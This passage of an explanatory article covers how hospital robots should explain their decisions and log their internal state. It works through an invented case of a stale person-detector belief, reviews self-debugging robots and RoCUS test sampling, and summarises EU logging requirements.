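An operator may have only seconds to decide, so the screen should show the cause, a possible action and the time available. For the stopped robot, it could read: "Person blocking corridor. Ask them to step aside or take the sample. Due in 10 minutes." Arnold and colleagues point out that a person in a hospital room can't wait for a thorough audit of the system, but shouldn't receive a rationalisation unconnected to its design either. The short answer should therefore come from the same records as the long one. It should also explain inaction that looks like a fault. In one of their examples, a robot with little power stays still because a child is blocking its charging station. An operator who isn't told about the child may think the robot has failed to recharge.

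A developer with a day to find a fault needs data instead of an explanation in sentences. They need the exact battery charge, the planner's estimate for the detour, the options it rejected, the software version and enough recorded input to rerun the decision with one value changed.

An investigator may open the log months after an incident, when the hospital has updated the robot and staff have forgotten the details. The investigator needs unaltered records with matching clocks across modules, including a record of what the operator saw and did. The robot should save each answer it gives, because an explanation generated later from the same log may be worded differently. Archibald and colleagues distinguish their own logs, which help people work with an agent as it runs, from another group's recorder, which stores an agent's beliefs and plans for later forensic analysis. A hospital needs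 both kinds of log, and a summary written for the operator can't replace the full record.

### How displays fail

A display with too much information can overload operators, so that they take longer to decide, read only the first line or ask for something already on the screen. Adding information doesn't always overload them, though, since workload did not rise in the squad experiment. The hospital should therefore time operators as they make real decisions with each version of the display, and count their mistakes. A good first version would give a short contrastive answer, with the full explanation and measurements available on request.

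People may also trust a fluent answer that is wrong. Staff may repeat the robot's explanation without checking it, or approve its plan when the camera image contradicts it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. In earlier experiments with RoboLeader, software that helps one person manage several robots, people became complacent when it was highly autonomous.

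*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a way to test whether people notice when a drone has misread its surroundings. Participants watched videos of missions in which drones explained their behaviour. Some explanations were false, such as a claim to have detected mist on a clear day. The researchers froze the video after an explanation and checked whether participants had noticed the error. A hospital could run the same test with a robot that reports a person ahead when the camera shows a coat on a drip stand.

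To reduce the risk of invented reasons, the software can limit the language model to rewording entries retrieved from the log, attach the source and time to each claim, and print "not recorded" when there is no entry. The answer can still repeat a false belief from the log, such as "person ahead" when nobody was there. Showing the camera image beside the answer, as the DIARC timeline does, gives staff a chance to catch that error.

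Alarms fail when people stop responding to them. The signs are that operators dismiss alerts within a second or two without opening the camera view, or take longer to answer them each week. Frequent false alarms are a likely cause, so the robot should run an independent check before alerting anyone, and send the alert only when there is something for a person to do.

Repeated alerts about the same problem add to the burden. Archibald and colleagues let designers write rules that notify a person when the agent believes a condition holds. For example, a drone that has made an emergency landing sends its coordinates to a human teammate. A rule doesn't trigger again while its earlier notification is still active. This prevents a stream of identical messages but could hide a problem that is getting worse. If the hospital robot sent a "battery low" alert at 18% and that alert was still active at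 3%, the robot wouldn't send another. Designers should give the lower battery level its own rule and a different message, such as "Robot may not reach dock. Collect sample now."

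## Tracing a fault from the log

A robot's screen could still show "Person blocking corridor" a minute after the person has left. The message would match the robot's stored belief, so rewording it would not help. A developer needs to find out why the robot still holds that belief and whether it is keeping the robot from moving.

### What the log should hold

The table sets out a usable state log for the hospital robot, with invented examples.

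| Entry | Example | What to store with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Laser: nearest object 6.2 m | Sensor and time of measurement |
| Belief | Person 1.0 m ahead | Source, and time of the observation behind it |
| Active goal | Deliver sample by 10:00 | Status, separate value, weight and who set it |
| Slack | 4.0 | Units, and the limit that restricted the speed |
| Confidence | 0.97 that the object is a person | How and when the software calculated it |
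| Recommendation | Global planner: main corridor | The data the module used |
| Command | 0 m/s | The module that issued it |
| Versions | Controller 4.2, map of 09:30 | Settings and thresholds in force |

The log needs two timestamps for each belief, one for when the software last wrote it and one for when sensor data last supported it. Some programs rewrite every belief on each cycle, so a belief can look a fraction of a second old when the observation behind it is a minute old.

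Each entry should also be labeled as measured by a sensor, used by the planner, estimated by a probe or generated by a language model. Without these labels, a developer could give a probe's estimate the same weight as a variable that controls the wheels.

### Sampling rate and storage

A log that takes one sample a second has a 20% chance of catching an event that lasts 0.2 seconds, such as a brief trip of the safety monitor. The robot should therefore log each change of goal, plan, belief or safety status when it happens, and sample continuous quantities such as speed and slack as often as the controller updates them.

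If the robot stores 200 values of 8 bytes each, 20 times a second, they take up only about 0.12 GB an hour. One uncompressed colour camera with 640 × 480 pixels produces about 33 GB an hour at ten images a second. OpenVLA's 33 sets of 4,096 activations, at 2 bytes each and five steps a second, would add about 4.9 GB an hour for a single position in the model's input, and each image takes up many positions.

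One compromise is to keep all the numbers but buffer only the last few minutes of images and activations. The robot saves the buffer permanently when it halts unexpectedly or raises an alarm, or when staff override it. This loses the evidence if the cause came earlier, such as a mapping mistake 20 minutes before, or if nobody noticed the fault in time. Camera images from a ward also show patients, which is another reason to limit how many the robot keeps.

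A developer can recompute activations later from the saved input, provided the hospital has kept the exact model and its settings. Other things can't be recovered:

- sensor readings that the robot discarded;
- the order in which messages reached each module;
- the random numbers that a controller such as π0 used to build a movement;
- options that the planner rejected without recording them;
- anything that happened out of range of the sensors.

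### The debugging procedure

1. Fix the moment when the behaviour went wrong. This is the earliest command that did not suit the real situation, and it may come well before the first complaint.
2. Check the inputs for missing, frozen or late messages, and for clocks that disagree.
3. Compare the robot's beliefs with the world at that moment, using camera images, a different sensor or a witness.
4. Test for goal conflict, uncertainty and disagreement, using the slack and separate goal values, the confidence figures and the modules' recommendations.
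5. Replay the decision with one item changed. Replay it unchanged beforehand, because a replay that doesn't reproduce the original command can't explain it.
6. Repair the cause that the replay points to.
7. Rerun the repaired software on similar cases, including some in which the old behaviour was right.

The inputs and beliefs come before the conflict test because the software calculates slack and confidence from them, so a false belief can produce a false conflict.

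A replay of recorded data is reliable only until the robot moves differently than it did in the recording. If the robot halted in the recording but drives on in the replay, the next recorded image still shows the view from where it halted. To see what would have happened after that, the developer needs a simulator or a trial in the corridor.

### Why the hospital robot stayed still

The robot halted in the corridor at 09:50 with the sample due at 10:00. At 09:51:30 a nurse reported that it was still there. Below is a short extract from an invented log.

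| Time | Camera image | Laser, nearest object | Belief | Age of observation | Slack | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50:00 | Person | 1.0 m | Person 1.0 m ahead | 0 s | 4.0 | 0 m/s |
| 09:50:20 | Person | 1.0 m | Person 1.0 m ahead | 0 s | 4.0 | 0 m/s |
| 09:50:30 | Empty corridor | 6.2 m | Person 1.0 m ahead | 6 s | 4.0 | 0 m/s |
| 09:51:30 | Empty corridor | 6.2 m | Person 1.0 m ahead | 66 s | 4.0 | 0 m/s |

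The slack, which measures how much progress the controller has given up, is high in every row. The robot's next target is 4 m away and the controller calls for 1 m/s, so standing still gives a slack of 4 × 1 = 4 m²/s. The limit listed in the log as responsible is the rule to keep 1 m from people. A developer who read only these entries would diagnose a conflict between delivering the sample and keeping a safe distance, and might raise the weight on delivery.

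Following the procedure leads to a different cause. The halt at 09:50:00 was correct because a person stood in the way. The camera images show that the person left at 09:50:26, so the behaviour went wrong then. The laser and camera were working, but the person detector, the program that looks for people in the images, had sent its last message at 09:50:24. The belief store still treated that message as current.

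The other test results now make sense. The conflict was real for the first 26 seconds, and afterwards a false belief produced the same slack. The confidence figure stayed at 0.97 because the detector had stopped updating it, so it did not reflect any uncertainty. The belief contradicted the laser reading, which showed 6.2 m of clear corridor. The safety monitor had not tripped, and the controller issued the command to stay still.

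The developer replays the decision at 09:51:30, changing one item each time. In this controller, the robot's speed in metres per second can't exceed its spare distance from the person in metres.

| Change | Speed | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s | 4.0 |
| Penalty on slack raised tenfold | 0 m/s | 4.0 |
| Distance from people cut to 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s at first, then another halt | 2.0 at first |
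| Outdated belief removed | About 1 m/s | Close to 0 |

Only removing the false belief that somebody is there lets the delivery continue, so the apparent goal conflict was a perception fault. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because the distance rule has no slack. Shortening the required distance lets the robot move forward only half a metre before it stops again for the nonexistent person, and it would bring the robot closer to real people on every later trip.

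To repair the fault, the software should change the belief to "unknown" after one second without a message, keep the robot still, restart the detector and alert the operator if no new reading arrives. This is safer than deleting the belief when messages stop, which would make the robot treat a broken detector as proof of an empty corridor. The developer should test this rule by freezing the detector both while a person is present and after they have left. Someone also has to find out why the detector stopped.

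### The same halt with a VLA

Suppose a VLA drives the robot instead. The images, laser readings and commands in the log are still measurements, but the network has no named limits for calculating slack, no separate goal values and no stored "person ahead" entry. The log instead has a probe's reading of 0.91 for "person ahead" and the model's sentence "waiting for the person to pass". Either could be wrong about what is stopping the robot.

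The explanation that fitted the hand-written controller may not be possible here. A model such as OpenVLA works from the current image alone, so it has no memory that could retain the person. If the probe reports a person in an empty corridor, the developer should check which image the model received. A frozen camera feed would explain the report, and the fault would be in the inputs. If the image was current, either the probe was wrong or something in the picture, such as a coat on a drip stand, had the same effect as a person. A model that receives its own earlier text, however, can carry a false sentence from one step to the next.

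Developers can't delete a belief by name here, so they have to rely more on replay. They run the same version of the model on the saved image, with the saved random numbers if the model uses any, and then change one input at a time.

| Change that makes the robot move | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| Replacing an old image with the current one | Camera feed |
| Removing the coat from the image | The model's perception |
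| Removing the sentence about waiting | Text carried over from earlier steps |
| Rewording the instruction | The model's response to language |

If none of these works, the developer can inject activations from a run in which the robot drove down the same corridor, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The developer should record a clear result by stating what happened in the test, such as "in replay, removing the coat from the image made the robot move".

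The repair is also less direct. Developers might add demonstrations with coats and drip stands, or write a rule outside the network that triggers a second look when the robot is halted and the laser shows a clear path. After any retraining, they would have to test the probe again.

### Robots that test their own faults

A developer usually investigates after the event, when the corridor has changed, but a robot can run some tests while the fault is still present. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Self-Debugging Robots*, built a system that does this for a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. They linked eight checks to 16 parts of the robot and ten possible faults. One check compares the robot's speed with the commanded speed, and another tests whether the camera can see the gripper. When a check fails, the software flags the parts connected to it, and the faults that could affect those parts, as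 possible causes.

The robot then looks for an informative test. It discards tests whose results it already has. It also discards tests that bear on every suspected fault, because their results couldn't tell the faults apart. From the rest, it tries to choose one that bears on about half the suspected faults. If eight faults were equally likely and every test split them evenly, three tests would narrow them to one fault. A planner works out the movements that each test needs.

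In one demonstration, Thierauf and Scheutz blocked the depth camera on the robot's head, so the navigation software registered obstacles wherever the robot turned. The robot's wheels were moving as commanded, but it made no progress. It raised its gripper to the camera, which didn't detect it, so either the camera or the arm was at fault. It then put the gripper in front of its laser scanner, which did detect it, so the arm was working. The robot had no test to distinguish a broken camera from a covered one. It had a remedy only for a covered camera, so it swept its arm across its face, cleared the obstruction and finished the trip.

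Another demonstration shows that a remedy can work even when the log contains the wrong diagnosis. The researchers covered the laser scanner to imitate damage. A sweep of the arm didn't help, so the software concluded that the scanner was broken, ignored its data and drove on slowly. But a cover that the arm can't remove produces the same evidence as a broken scanner. The log should therefore record "sweep did not restore scanner" as well as the conclusion, so that a technician checks for a cover before ordering a part. A hospital might refuse to let a robot drive among patients without its scanner, even slowly.

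The system handled two faults at once when the researchers taped over the head camera and slowed the left wheel. It ignored the camera, then corrected the steering for the drift. When they triggered the emergency stop, every test failed because the robot couldn't move. The system was left with a long list of possible faults, with a power failure the most likely, and called for help.

The four demonstrations used one robot and did not measure a success rate. People had written most of the graph, and the software could find only faults on its list. It also assumed that test results were reliable, so it could not be relied on to diagnose intermittent faults such as a loose cable.

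The hospital robot could test its person detector with a much smaller movement. If it turned 10° to the left, a working detector should report that the person had shifted about 10° to the right in its view, while a frozen detector would keep reporting the old position. The test takes a second or two and doesn't require an arm.

Sometimes the fault lies in an assumption about the world rather than in a part of the robot. In *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues extended Dora, the CogX project's office-exploring robot, so that it could explain its own failures. Told to find a magazine in an unfamiliar building, Dora assumed that an unvisited place led to a meeting room (probability 0.30) and that the room contained a magazine (0.80), so its plan had about a 24% chance of success.

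When the search failed, the software compared the observations the plan had predicted with those Dora had made. It then looked for extra assumptions under which the real observations would have been expected. Dora next planned to find a person and ask whether the room held a container with the magazine inside. To reduce computing time, the software waited until there was an unexplained failure before considering how actions can fail. This method needs a stored prediction for each step, so a log of only the robot's observations would not be enough.

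### Finding similar cases

The final step of the procedure calls for similar cases, and one recorded halt doesn't show which cases are similar. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, developed a way to sample situations that are likely to occur and also bring out a chosen behaviour. For a controller that always responds in the same way to the same situation t, the probability of choosing that situation is proportional to

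π(t) × exp(−(b(t) − b*)²/2σ²)

Here π(t) is how often the situation occurs, b(t) measures the behaviour it produces, b* is the behaviour of interest, and σ sets how closely b(t) must match b*.

Suppose the developer uses RoCUS to look for needless halts of 60 seconds, with σ set to 10 seconds. One situation causes a 50-second halt and occurs on 2% of trips, so its weight is 0.02 × 0.61, or about 0.012. Another causes a halt of exactly 60 seconds but occurs on only 0.01% of trips, so its weight is 0.0001. RoCUS would select the first situation about 120 times as often as the second. Howard's method, which evolves test worlds, would favour whichever situation made the robot perform worst, even if it almost never occurred.

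To draw the samples, the software repeatedly makes a small change to the current situation and runs the controller. In the simplest version, it always moves to the new situation if the new weight is higher than the old one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. Zhou and colleagues found that several thousand samples were typically enough. If each simulated trip took ten seconds, 5,000 of them would take about 14 hours on one computer.

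The researchers used RoCUS on a simulated navigation task and a simulated seven-jointed arm. In the navigation task, they looked for cases where the robot kept close to a straight line. In those cases, a robot controlled by a neural network trained on demonstrations mostly passed obstacles on the left, although nothing in the network's design favoured one side. The researchers repeated the sampling from many starting points and found the same bias, so they attributed it to the training data or the training process. The robot also passed very close to obstacles, because the software used to smooth the demonstrations had pulled the demonstrated paths tight around the obstacles.

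The arm had to reach under a table divider, and one hand-designed controller often failed. Zhou and colleagues sampled the controller's most successful attempts and found that all the targets were on the left. The sampling didn't explain this pattern, so the researchers had to work out that parts of the arm were catching on the divider when it reached to the right. After they increased the clearance around the divider, the sampled successes had targets on both sides.

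Zhou and colleagues suggest using RoCUS after a real-world anomaly to collect more examples and look for what they share. For the hospital robot, this would work only if the simulator could freeze the person detector, because varying people, beds and lighting with a working detector would never reproduce the halt. The developer would also need a realistic estimate of how often each situation occurs, which could come from the hospital's logs.

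### What standards and law require

Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to store sensor data and relevant internal status. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. The amount a robot must record depends on the level its maker aims for.

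Binding rules are on the way in Europe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers autonomous mobile machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it takes effect on 20 January 2027. A machine will have to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. The regulation also sets two logging periods:

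- For five years after each upload of safety software, the machine must be able to keep a log of software versions and of data about interventions.
- Machines that have self-evolving behaviour and operate with varying autonomy must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. They must retain these data for one year.

The duty to record decision-making seems to go beyond inputs and outputs, but the provision doesn't list beliefs, goals or confidence figures. A manufacturer might argue that recording a distance, a limit and a flag is enough. The duty covers only systems that perform a safety function. If the manufacturer counted only the monitor that stops the wheels as such a system, the hospital robot could comply without storing the outdated belief that held it in the corridor.

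More detailed rules should follow. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, exempted high-risk AI in machinery from direct application of the AI Act's technical requirements. The Council of the EU (2026) gave possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as a reason. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

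The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These are events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its operation. The text doesn't mention internal state. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect for machinery will depend on what the Commission writes.

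A hospital can't count on these records for its own debugging. The Machinery Regulation sets both logging periods only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A hospital that wants to know why its robot stopped should therefore make sure the purchase contract specifies what the state log must contain, how long it must be kept and the hospital's right to access it.
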